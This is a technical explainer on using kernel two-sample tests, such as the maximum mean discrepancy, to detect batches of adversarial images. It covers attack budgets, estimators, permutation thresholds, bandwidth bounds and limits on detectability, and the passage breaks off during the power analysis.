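# Kernel two-sample tests for detecting adversarial examples: power, kernel choice and sample size

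## How a kernel two-sample test is applied to adversarial examples

A kernel two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data points come from the same probability distribution. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) first applied it to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. Researchers have since studied the test as a possible defence for image classifiers. A defender who holds a set of known clean inputs can compare incoming inputs with that set, a batch at a time, and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

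### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why tiny changes to an image can have large effects. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average absolute size *m*. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε*mn*. An image has thousands of pixels, so this shift can be large even when ε is small. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum. This is consistent with an earlier observation, cited in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), that classifiers get adversarial images wrong far more often than images with much stronger random noise.

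The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In most detection experiments it applies to each pixel separately, so |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, where *x* is the clean image, *x′* is the altered one, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Ordinary digital images store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often write budgets as fractions of 255; 8/255 is about 0.03. Budgets above 0.5 make no sense because, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out, an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label.

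Seven attacks recur in the detection experiments. For a detector, the relevant facts about them are how large their changes are and how visible.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the full budget in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with an imperceptible change of 0.007, and used 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where people could still read the results. At large budgets the method ruins the image.
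- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and clips the result back to the budget. Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16/255 or less in most of their experiments, because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if at all.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM from a random starting point. The usual budgets, from Madry and colleagues, are 0.3 on MNIST, which shows clearly, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which barely shows.
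- The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that still produces the wrong label, so its changes tend to be hard to see. FGSM, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, remark, trades that closeness for speed.
- Square alters random square patches by up to the budget, without any access to the model's gradients. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, ran it at budgets from 0.0235 to 0.0784, or 6/255 to 20/255, so from faint to somewhat noticeable.
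- AutoAttack runs four attacks, Square among them, inside one budget, and its changes are as large and as visible as that budget permits. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested budgets from 8/255 down to 1/255, a single brightness step.
- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes few pixels but changes them completely. In Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, it set 32 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels to full intensity on average, which leaves visible speckles on a digit that people can still read.

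A per-pixel budget is of little use for measuring JSMA's changes, since JSMA alters only a few pixels but may turn them from black to white. Papernot and colleagues measured the share of pixels altered and used paid volunteers to test how much alteration left a digit recognizable. The volunteers correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, 90% of digits with up to about 14% of their pixels altered, and 71% of digits with more alteration.

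None of these attacks succeeds every time. Kurakin and colleagues call every output of an attack an adversarial image, whether or not the classifier mislabels it. Gao and colleagues define adversarial data as the points within the budget that maximise the classifier's loss, and these points are not necessarily misclassified. A batch of "adversarial examples" in an experiment can therefore include some inputs that the model classifies correctly.

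### The detection problem

The defender has a reference set *X* of *n* clean inputs, drawn independently from a distribution *P*. A batch *Y* of *m* new inputs arrives from an unknown distribution *Q*. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*, meaning that the batch is ordinary traffic, and the alternative is that *P* ≠ *Q*. Statistical adversarial detection uses a two-sample test to decide between them. The defender needs no examples of the attack and makes no assumption about which attack was used. The batch may mix clean and adversarial inputs in unknown proportions.

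The test makes a false alarm, or Type I error, when it flags a batch drawn from *P*, and a miss, or Type II error, when it fails to flag a batch drawn from a different distribution. The level of the test, α, is an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm. The defender sets it in advance, usually at 0.05. Power is the probability that the test flags a batch whose distribution differs from *P*, or one minus the probability of a miss. Neither level nor power means much without the other. As Gao and colleagues note, a test that rejected every batch would have perfect power against attacks but be useless on clean data.

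An alarm means that the *m* inputs, taken together, do not look like draws from *P*. It does not identify the adversarial ones. That requires a detector that examines inputs individually. Zhou and colleagues envision the test monitoring a queue of recent queries and, after an alarm, slowing down the source, switching on more demanding defences or calling in a human. An alarm also does not establish that there was an attack. The null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, so a harmless change in the incoming images, such as one caused by a new camera, can trigger a rejection if it alters what the test measures. A batch that passes may be clean, or it may contain too few adversarial inputs, with too small a change, for a test with that sample size to detect.

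### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

Kernel tests need a single number for the distance between two distributions, and they build it from pairwise similarities. A kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs, each written out as one long list of pixel values. The bandwidth σ fixes the distance scale. Identical inputs score 1, inputs one bandwidth apart score 0.61, two bandwidths 0.14 and three bandwidths 0.01. Some authors drop the factor 2 in the exponent, so a quoted bandwidth means little without its formula.

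A valid kernel *k* must be positive definite. This guarantees that there is a feature map φ from inputs to vectors in a (possibly infinite-dimensional) space, with *k*(*x*, *y*) equal to the inner product ⟨φ(*x*), φ(*y*)⟩. This space is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and its elements are functions on the inputs. The test requires only values of *k*, so there is no need to compute φ.

The mean embedding of a distribution *P* is the average feature vector of its draws, μ_P = E[φ(*x*)]. Read as a function, its value at a point *t* is E[*k*(*x*, *t*)], the average similarity between *t* and a random draw from *P*. A whole distribution thus becomes one point in the feature space, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two such points:

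$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\lVert \mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert .$$

The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012), the paper this literature builds on. If some function *f* of the inputs has different averages under *P* and *Q*, the distributions differ. MMD is the largest such difference, or gap, that any *f* in the feature space with norm at most 1 can achieve. If all bounded continuous functions were allowed, the largest gap would still be zero exactly when *P* = *Q*, but the class would be too rich to use with finite samples, because some function in it always separates two finite sets of distinct points. Within the restricted class, the gap for a given *f* is ⟨*f*, μ_P − μ_Q⟩, which is largest when *f* points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, so MMD is the length of that vector. The maximising function,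 called the witness function, is positive where *P* has more mass nearby and negative where *Q* has more.

Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives the form that people compute:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathrm{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathrm{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathrm{E}[k(x,y)],$$

with *x* and *x′* independent draws from *P*, and *y* and *y′* independent draws from *Q*. The expression is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity across them. If *P* = *Q*, all the averages agree and the result is zero.

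A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of zero implies *P* = *Q* only if the kernel is characteristic, as Gaussian kernels are. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because it cannot separate two distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently heavy tails. Being characteristic is a property defined on the exact distributions, which a defender would need unlimited data to know. With a finite batch, two characteristic kernels can differ enormously in power.

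The kernel *k* can compare two images by their raw pixels or, if it is a deep kernel, by the features a neural network computes from them. The formulas for MMD are the same in both cases.

### Estimating MMD from two samples

The defender does not know *P* or *Q*, so averages over the samples must stand in for the expectations. Gretton and colleagues give an unbiased estimator of the squared MMD:

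$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u=S_X+S_Y-2\,S_{XY}.$$

Here *S_X* is the average similarity between two different inputs in the reference set, taken over all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. *S_Y* is the same average over the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs within the batch, and *S_XY* is the average over all *nm* pairs of a reference input and a batch input. Both within-sample averages leave out comparisons of an input with itself, because these always equal 1 under a Gaussian kernel and carry no information about the distribution. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true squared MMD. When *P* = *Q*, that average is zero, so the estimate is often negative even though a squared distance cannot be negative.

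The biased estimator keeps the self-comparisons, so its within-sample averages run over all *n*² and *m*² pairs. With a Gaussian kernel, where every self-comparison equals 1, it becomes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b=\frac{1+(n-1)\,S_X}{n}+\frac{1+(m-1)\,S_Y}{m}-2\,S_{XY}.$$

This is the exact squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two samples, so it is never negative. As an estimate it is too large on average, because comparing inputs with themselves raises the first term by (1 − *S_X*)/*n* and the second by (1 − *S_Y*)/*m*. The excess vanishes as the samples grow, so *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes the estimator as biased but consistent. Both versions need a number of kernel evaluations proportional to (*n* + *m*)².

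For samples of equal size, Gao and colleagues use a slightly shorter unbiased formula, which pairs the *i*-th reference input with the *i*-th batch input and leaves out the similarity within each pair. It has almost the same variance as the full estimator, though its value depends a little on the order of the inputs.

Energy distance is a close relative that appears beside MMD in several papers. Its squared value is

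$$D^2(P,Q)=2\,\mathrm{E}\lVert x-y\rVert-\mathrm{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert-\mathrm{E}\lVert y-y'\rVert ,$$

the same combination of terms with plain distance in place of similarity and the signs reversed. Grosse and colleagues call it a special case of MMD in which one applies no kernel. More precisely, the negative distance plays the kernel's part, and there is no bandwidth to choose. The two measures often agree. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports both for five image collections compared with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and they put the five in the same order, from 0.088 (MMD) and 0.54 (energy distance) for the nearest to 0.43 and 2.31 for the farthest.

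### Setting the threshold by permutation

To interpret an estimate of, say, 0.02, the defender has to know how large the estimate tends to be when the batch is clean. That depends on the kernel, the sample sizes and the unknown *P*. The standard solution is a permutation test. If *P* = *Q*, then all *n* + *m* inputs are draws from one distribution and the labels "reference" and "batch" are arbitrary, so reshuffling them should not systematically change the statistic. Zhou and colleagues set out the procedure as follows.

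1. Compute the statistic *T* on the actual reference set and batch.
2. Pool all *n* + *m* inputs.
3. Put the pool in a random order, treat the first *n* inputs as a new reference set and the remaining *m* as a new batch, and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are *R* shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as *T*, add one, and divide by *R* + 1. The result is the p-value. Flag the batch if it is at most α.

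The added one counts the actual arrangement, which is itself one of the possible orderings. Under the null hypothesis, *T* is equally likely to take any rank among the *R* + 1 values, so the chance that it lands in the top fraction α is at most α. This holds for any number of shuffles and any sample size. However, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(*R* + 1), so with too few shuffles the test can never reject the null hypothesis. At a level of 0.05, it needs at least 19 shuffles. Many papers describe the same test using a threshold, the value that only a fraction α of the shuffled statistics exceed.

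The argument assumes that the inputs are independent draws. An attacker who makes many versions of one image violates this assumption, so Gao and colleagues replace the permutations with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random weights.

There are also thresholds that need no resampling. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and two samples of size *m*, Gretton and colleagues prove that a test has level α if it rejects when the biased MMD (the square root of the estimate above) reaches

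$$\sqrt{2/m}\,\left(1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\right).$$

With 50 inputs on each side and α = 0.05, this threshold is 0.69, while the statistic can never exceed 1.41 with a Gaussian kernel. The bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution, and the paper that derives it calls it conservative. Permutation sets the threshold from the data instead, which generally makes the test more sensitive.

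### An example with four points

As an example, let the samples be *X* = {0, 1} and *Y* = {2, 3}, and let the kernel be Gaussian with bandwidth 1. The similarity between two points is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

*X* contains one pair, at distance 1, so the first term of the unbiased estimator is 0.607. *Y* also contains one pair at distance 1, so its term is also 0.607. The four pairs across the two samples have distances 2, 3, 1 and 2, and their average similarity is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.77.

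The permutation test can use every assignment of points to samples instead of a random subset, because there are only six ways to choose which two of the four points form the reference set. Swapping the two samples leaves the statistic unchanged, so these six choices give three distinct splits, each counted twice.

| Split of the four points | Unbiased squared MMD | Biased squared MMD | Squared energy distance |
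|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} (actual) | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 | 0.22 | −1 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 | 0.57 | −1 |

The energy column also leaves out self-comparisons, so its values can be negative. The unbiased values sum to zero, as they do for any data, because similarity within samples and similarity across samples are equal when averaged over all splits. The biased values are all positive but rank the splits in the same order, as always happens with a Gaussian kernel and samples of equal size, so both estimators give the same p-value here.

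The actual split gives the largest value in every column. Of the six labellings, only its mirror image matches it, so the p-value is 2/6, or about 0.33. This is far from significant at the 0.05 level, even though *X* and *Y* do not overlap. Drawing more random shuffles would not help, since about a third of them would reproduce 0.77. A better kernel would not help either, because the mirror image always ties with the actual split. Only more data can lower the smallest possible p-value. With three points on each side there are 20 labellings, and the minimum is 2/20 = 0.10. With four there are 70, and the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03, so four points per side is the smallest equal-sized comparison in which this test can reject at the 0.05 level.

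## Theory: how far adversarial inputs differ from clean ones, and how much a kernel sees

An attack that makes a classifier fail on most inputs must produce inputs whose distribution is far from the clean one. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels may still capture very little of the difference. Both claims have short proofs, the first based on error rates.

### A successful attack implies a large difference

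The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_B\,|P(B)-Q(B)| .$$

The total variation distance (TV) between *P* and *Q* is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they never overlap. For a test that decides between *P* and *Q* from a single input, the lowest possible sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities is 1 − TV.

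Write *h*(*x*) for the label that the classifier gives an image, *f*(*x*) for the true label, and *E* for the set of images on which the two disagree. Then *P*(*E*) is the clean error rate. An attack turns *x* into *x′*, and researchers score the classifier's answer against the label of the original *x*. If the perturbation keeps the true label, so that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), every altered image that the classifier gets wrong lies in *E*, and *Q*(*E*) is the error rate under attack. Since *E* is one of the events *B* in the definition,

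$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\ge\;Q(E)-P(E)=\text{error under attack}-\text{clean error}.$$

A classifier that falls from 95% accuracy to 0% has error rates of 0.05 and 1, so the distance is at least 0.95. If accuracy falls only to 50%, the distance is at least 0.45. If only a tenth of the incoming inputs are adversarial, the distance shrinks to a tenth, and the lower bound in the first case drops from 0.95 to 0.095.

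The argument assumes that perturbations keep the true label. If an attack changes the true label of a fraction δ of the images, the bound falls by δ. When Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA, volunteers did about five percentage points worse on moderately altered digits than on clean ones, which suggests a loss of about 0.05. The argument also assumes that an image determines its label. For ambiguous images, *E* is an event about pairs of image and label, and the proof shows only that the distribution of pairs has changed.

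Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, prove a closely related result as their Theorem 1. They treat classification with two classes, count each error as a loss of 1, and make the same assumption about labels:

$$\text{error under attack}\;\le\;\text{clean error}+d_1(P,Q),\qquad d_1(P,Q)=2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Here *d*₁ is the L¹ divergence. Similar bounds for classifiers applied to a new kind of data usually include an extra constant, which disappears here because clean and adversarial images share the same true labels. The theorem alone gives a weaker guarantee than the direct argument. If accuracy falls from 95% to 0%, it gives 2 TV ≥ 0.95, so TV ≥ 0.475. The bound is a factor of two weaker because the proof integrates |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)| over all images, where *p* and *q* are the clean and adversarial densities. Only images that are more common under attack can raise the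 error rate, and they account for exactly half of that total.

Neither version gives the defender a usable test. The event that separates the distributions so well is "the classifier is wrong about this image", and checking it requires the true label, which the defender is using the classifier to predict. The bound does show that the distributions differ, so a lack of difference can't explain a failure to detect adversarial inputs.

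Total variation distance is also too sensitive to estimate from samples. Suppose clean images store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, while the attacker's software outputs values between the steps. The total variation distance is then 1, whatever the classifier does, even if every change is far smaller than one step. Zhang and colleagues note that a finite sample can hardly approximate the supremum over all events, so they use the MMD in their defence.

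That substitution weakens an inference they draw from the theorem, that an attacker who evades detection by bringing the adversarial distribution closer to the clean one must also do less damage. The inference is correct for total variation distance. But an attacker facing an MMD test only has to lower the MMD, which can be low even when the total variation distance is near 1.

### How much of the difference a Gaussian kernel registers

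The MMD is the distance between the average feature vectors of clean and adversarial inputs. Pair each clean image *x* with its altered version *x′*. The difference of the two averages is then the average of the individual differences, and the length of an average is at most the average length:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\bigl\lVert \mathrm{E}[\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')]\bigr\rVert\le \mathrm{E}\,\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert .$$

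For a Gaussian kernel the individual distances have a simple form. Let *d* = ‖*x* − *x′*‖ be the L2 size of the perturbation, its ordinary straight-line length. Because *k*(*x*, *x*) = 1,

$$\lVert\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\rVert^2=2-2\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\le\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where the last step uses 1 − e^(−u) ≤ u. Taking square roots and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\le\frac{\mathrm{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

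The MMD is at most the mean L2 size of the perturbation divided by the bandwidth. This bound holds for any image distribution, classifier or attack.

This bound is a special case of a known relation between the MMD and the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning*, Vayer and Gribonval (2021) show that the MMD is at most *C* times this distance if every function of norm 1 in the kernel's feature space has a slope of at most *C*. For the Gaussian kernel, the inequality above lets *C* be 1/σ. The attack is one way to move the clean distribution onto the adversarial one, so the Wasserstein distance cannot exceed the mean perturbation. Vayer and Gribonval also prove that no general bound holds in the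 other direction, so a large Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a large MMD. In *Optimal Transport Audio Distance with Learned Riemannian Ground Metrics*, Jeong (2026) uses the squared form of the general upper bound to argue that a kernel-based measure of audio quality understates differences between distributions.

CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. At a budget of 8/255 per value, the L2 size of a perturbation is at most 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. With a bandwidth of 18, which is about the distance between two images that typically differ by a third of the brightness range at each value, the MMD is at most 1.74/18 ≈ 0.097. The squared MMD is therefore at most about 0.009, compared with the maximum of 2 that a Gaussian kernel allows.

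The worst-case threshold of Gretton and colleagues falls to 0.097 only at about 2,550 inputs in each sample. Permutation thresholds are lower, so a good test needs fewer inputs than this, but the signal is still small.

The bound grows with the square of the budget, so at 1/255 the squared MMD on CIFAR-10 is at most 0.00015. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 across 784 pixels allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 8.4. With an illustrative bandwidth of 10, the bound on the squared MMD is then 0.71, about 75 times the CIFAR-10 bound at 8/255. Detecting attacks on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 is therefore weak evidence that a test can detect faint perturbations of photographs.

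Only the size of the perturbation relative to the bandwidth matters. Many researchers use the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth from the median distance between pairs of inputs, so multiplying all the data by a constant leaves the kernel values unchanged. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) relies on this invariance to compare the internal representations of different networks, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed representations at a time. Its kernel is exp(−distance²/median²), without the usual factor of 2 in the denominator, so σ is the median divided by √2. For a median of 18, the bandwidth is then 12.7 and the bound on the squared MMD doubles to 0.019.

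### Why the true value is usually lower

The bound is tight only if every perturbation pushes the average feature vector in the same direction. Usually the pushes partly cancel. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the perturbations of two independently drawn clean images *x*₁ and *x*₂. For perturbations that are small relative to the bandwidth, expanding the kernel gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{E}\left[k(x_1,x_2)\left(\langle\delta_1,\delta_2\rangle-\frac{\langle\delta_1,x_1-x_2\rangle\langle\delta_2,x_1-x_2\rangle}{\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

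The main term is the inner product ⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩, averaged over pairs of different images and weighted by how similar the images are. It is large when an attacker adds the same pattern to every image. When each image gets its own pattern, the inner products are positive for some pairs and negative for others, so the average can be close to zero even though every perturbation uses the full budget.

The cancellation is easiest to see at very large bandwidths. *k*(*x*₁, *x*₂) is then close to 1 for all pairs, and the squared MMD approaches the squared difference between the two means, divided by σ². *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves this limit for one-dimensional data with finite fourth moments, and the same expansion works in higher dimensions. A test with such a kernel therefore compares mostly average images. Suppose that an attack raises each pixel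 value by the full 8/255 in 55% of images and lowers it by 8/255 in the other 45%. The mean then shifts by a tenth of the budget. The squared difference of the means is 1% of what it would be if every image received the same full-size shift, so the signal is roughly 0.00009 where the bound is 0.009.

How much the perturbations from real attacks cancel out across images has to be measured. Gradient-based attacks exploit the weaknesses of one classifier, and the same weaknesses may affect different images, so the perturbations need not behave like random patterns.

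### What a smaller bandwidth gains and costs

Halving the bandwidth quadruples the bound on the squared MMD, but it also lowers *k*(*x*₁, *x*₂), the weight on every pair in the expansion above. The table shows an idealised case on CIFAR-10 in which all pairs of clean images are exactly 18 apart. The attacker adds the same pattern to every image, with an L2 norm of 1.74 and at right angles to the differences between images.

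| Bandwidth | Upper bound on squared MMD | Similarity of two images 18 apart | Approximate squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 0.009 | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| 12.7 | 0.019 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |

The squared MMD peaks at a bandwidth of 12.7, the typical distance between images divided by √2, and falls sharply as the bandwidth shrinks. At a bandwidth of 1.74, equal to the size of the perturbation, two images 18 apart have a similarity below 10⁻²³. The similarity between any two images, clean or adversarial, is then close to zero, so the kernel provides no useful basis for comparing them.

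The table shows that shrinking the bandwidth cannot make a raw-pixel kernel arbitrarily sensitive to small perturbations. It does not identify the best bandwidth, for two reasons. Real distances vary, so the closest pairs still contribute some information when the bandwidth is small. A smaller MMD can also be easier to detect if the sampling noise shrinks faster than the signal, which is why the power formula divides the signal by the noise.

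Another option is to apply the kernel to a network's features instead of to pixels. The perturbation-over-bandwidth bound still holds for such a deep kernel, but it depends on how far the features move. An attack that flips a classifier's answer has to change what the last layers compute, so a perturbation that is tiny in pixels can be large in those features. This does not work for every network. Jeong points out that a feature extractor hardly responds to perturbations in some directions, and that no comparison of feature distributions can recover them.

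### A scale law for fine changes

If the bandwidth matters this much, a defender would like a rule for setting it. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, derives one from a theorem about polynomial tests, which compare the averages of polynomials of the data under the two distributions. A test of degree 1 compares means, one of degree 2 also compares variances and covariances, and so on. Suppose that the distributions differ in a feature of width *s* that holds a fraction *f* of the probability, with the data scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Kaleche proves that a polynomial test needs a degree of at least

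$$N^*\ge\frac{\ln(1/f)}{2s}.$$

This is because a polynomial of limited degree cannot have an arbitrarily sharp peak. If a polynomial of degree *N* stays between −1 and 1 away from a feature of width *s*, it can rise to at most about e^(2Ns) at the feature. A feature that holds a fraction *f* of the probability then contributes at most *f* × e^(2Ns) to the average, and it stands out only when this is about as large as the contribution of everything else. For a feature of width 0.05 that holds 3% of the probability, the degree must be at least 36.

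The law gives only a lower bound on the degree, so it does not guarantee that a given degree is enough. Kaleche's counterexample is a disk with a hole in the middle, which has the same mean, covariance and fourth-order moments as a full disk. With a width of 0.3 and a fraction of 0.1, the law requires a degree of at least 3.8, but degree 4 fails. The law does not apply to the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which is not a polynomial test.

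In Kaleche's numerical work on the most efficient polynomials, those that approximate a Gaussian bump about as wide as the feature come close to the lower bound, though there is no proof that they reach it. A Gaussian kernel compares distributions using such bumps, so Kaleche predicts that the best bandwidth is about the width of the feature.

To check this, Kaleche took windows of 200 text embeddings (vectors that represent documents) and reduced them to about nine dimensions. He replaced a small fraction of each window with a compact blob of known radius, tried 24 bandwidths, and recorded which one best separated altered windows from unaltered ones. Over 26 runs, the median best bandwidth was 1.12 times the radius, with the middle half of the runs between 1.01 and 1.52 and the full range from 0.65 to 4.07. The runs with the highest ratios had two good bandwidths, one near the blob's radius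 and one near the typical distance between points, and which one separated the windows better was a matter of chance.

The bandwidth had a large effect in a second experiment, where Kaleche made the embeddings less diverse but restored their mean and covariance exactly. He scored each test by the probability that it gives an altered window a higher statistic than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median heuristic scored 0.60, and bandwidths of a quarter of the median or less scored 1.00.

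Applying the rule requires estimating the unknown width. Kaleche's estimator compares altered windows with clean ones and overestimates the width by a factor of 1.6 to 3, so he halves the result. The bandwidth this gives scored 0.95 in both settings he tried. In one of them, the best score in the earlier bandwidth sweep was only 0.83, so these scores vary a lot from run to run.

The rule does not transfer directly to adversarial images. Matching the bandwidth to the size of the perturbation, 1.74 on CIFAR-10, would leave no pairs of images close enough for the kernel to compare. A narrow kernel detects Kaleche's blob because the blob is a tight cluster, so the altered window contains unusually similar pairs. Adversarial images stay close to their own originals and form no such cluster. However, if an attacker submits many altered versions of one image, those versions lie close together, and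 a narrow kernel would detect them.

### Shifts that no test can detect

The bounds so far apply to particular kinds of test. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, asks when no test can detect an attack. In his model, *n* numbers are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The adversary sees them all and can then shift each one up or down by a fixed amount *a*, or leave it unchanged. The defender knows both *a* and the exact clean distribution.

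The answer depends on the share of numbers that the adversary leaves unchanged. Smirnov finds the critical share,

$$G(a)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{j\ge 0}\frac{(-1)^j}{1+2j}\exp\left(-\frac{(1+2j)^2\pi^2}{2a^2}\right).$$

If the rules force the adversary to leave less than a share *G* of the numbers unchanged, by any fixed margin, a test exists whose error rates both go to zero as *n* grows. If the adversary may leave slightly more than *G* unchanged, no test does appreciably better than guessing. For shifts of one standard deviation, *G* is about 0.009, so the adversary can move about 99% of the numbers undetected. For shifts of two standard deviations, *G* is 0.37, so the adversary can move 63% undetected.

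To evade detection, the adversary randomly shifts each number up, down or not at all. The probabilities depend on the number's value, and the adversary chooses them so that moves into each region balance moves out of it. The shifted numbers are again independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so no test can distinguish them from clean data. The defender's test divides the number line into bins of width *a*, labeled alternately plus and minus. Clean data fall in plus bins slightly more often, and a shift by *a* always moves a number into a bin with the opposite label.

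When the adversary has to shift every number, the critical shift shrinks very slowly as *n* grows. Smirnov writes the shift as *a* = *c*/√(ln *n*) and proves that a reliable test exists for *c* above π and that none exists for *c* below π/√2, about 2.22, but leaves the range between them open. For a million numbers, the two limits correspond to shifts of about 0.85 and 0.60 standard deviations. An adversary who had to choose the shifts before seeing the data would be much easier to catch, because shifts only somewhat larger than *n*^(−1/4), or about 0.03 for a million numbers, make the sum of squares noticeably too large.

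Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, study an adversary who must move a whole vector of *n* independent normal values by at least a given L2 distance. The adversary can evade detection if that distance is below about 2√*n*. Such a vector typically has length about √*n*, so replacing *x* with −*x* moves it about 2√*n* without changing its distribution. Longer moves produce vectors that are too long to be typical of that distribution. The conditions for detection extend to any distribution, but the proof that evasion is possible requires independent and symmetric values.

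The smallest shift a test can detect can depend heavily on how the clean data are distributed. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, analyses a test that adds up cos(π*x*/*a*) over all the values, a sum that changes sign when every value shifts by *a*. With a million normal values, this test keeps both error rates below 10% for shifts of about 0.90 standard deviations or more. For values from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak in the middle, 0.10 standard deviations is enough. Huang also disproves Mendelson and colleagues' conjecture that a single geometric quantity determines the critical size for every symmetric set of allowed changes, and knows of no testing method that works for all such sets.

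These thresholds apply only partly to images. If pixel brightness has a standard deviation of about 0.25, a budget of 8/255 is a shift of 0.13 standard deviations, far too small to detect in independent normal values. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a shift that is small relative to the overall spread can be detectable in a smooth area such as sky. The thresholds overstate the difficulty of detection by ignoring this correlation, but understate it by assuming that the defender knows the clean distribution, when a real defender has only a finite reference set.

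The adversaries in these models also do not have to fool a classifier. An attack that leaves the distribution of images unchanged has a total variation distance of zero, so by the error-rate argument it cannot raise any classifier's error rate as long as the true labels stay the same. An attacker on an image classifier therefore has to change the distribution enough to cause errors, and can go undetected only by changing it in ways that the defender's test misses.

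## Theory: how power depends on the kernel, the sample size and the dimension

An MMD estimate helps a defender only if it is large compared with its random error. That error shrinks at one rate when the batch is clean and at another when it is adversarial, and comparing the two rates gives a formula for power. We assume for now that the reference set and the batch each contain *n* inputs.

### Random error with a clean batch

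The average feature vector of *n* clean inputs differs from the true mean μ_P by a random vector whose length shrinks as 1/√*n*. If the tested batch is also clean, both sample averages estimate the same μ_P, so the squared distance between them is of order 1/*n*. The biased estimator then has mean 2(1 − E[*k*(*X*, *X′*)])/*n*, where *X* and *X′* are independent clean inputs. If a typical pair lies one bandwidth apart, this is about 0.79/*n*, or 0.016 with 50 inputs in each sample. The unbiased estimator removes this mean but still fluctuates from sample to sample.

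For large *n* those fluctuations follow a known pattern, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, state in an equivalent form:

$$n\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u\;\to\;2\sum_i\lambda_i\,(Z_i^2-1),$$

where the *Z*ᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The λᵢ are the variances of the clean feature vectors along their principal directions. With a Gaussian kernel they add up to 1 − E[*k*(*X*, *X′*)]. Let *r* be the value that this limit exceeds with probability α. The test then rejects when the estimate exceeds *r*/*n*.

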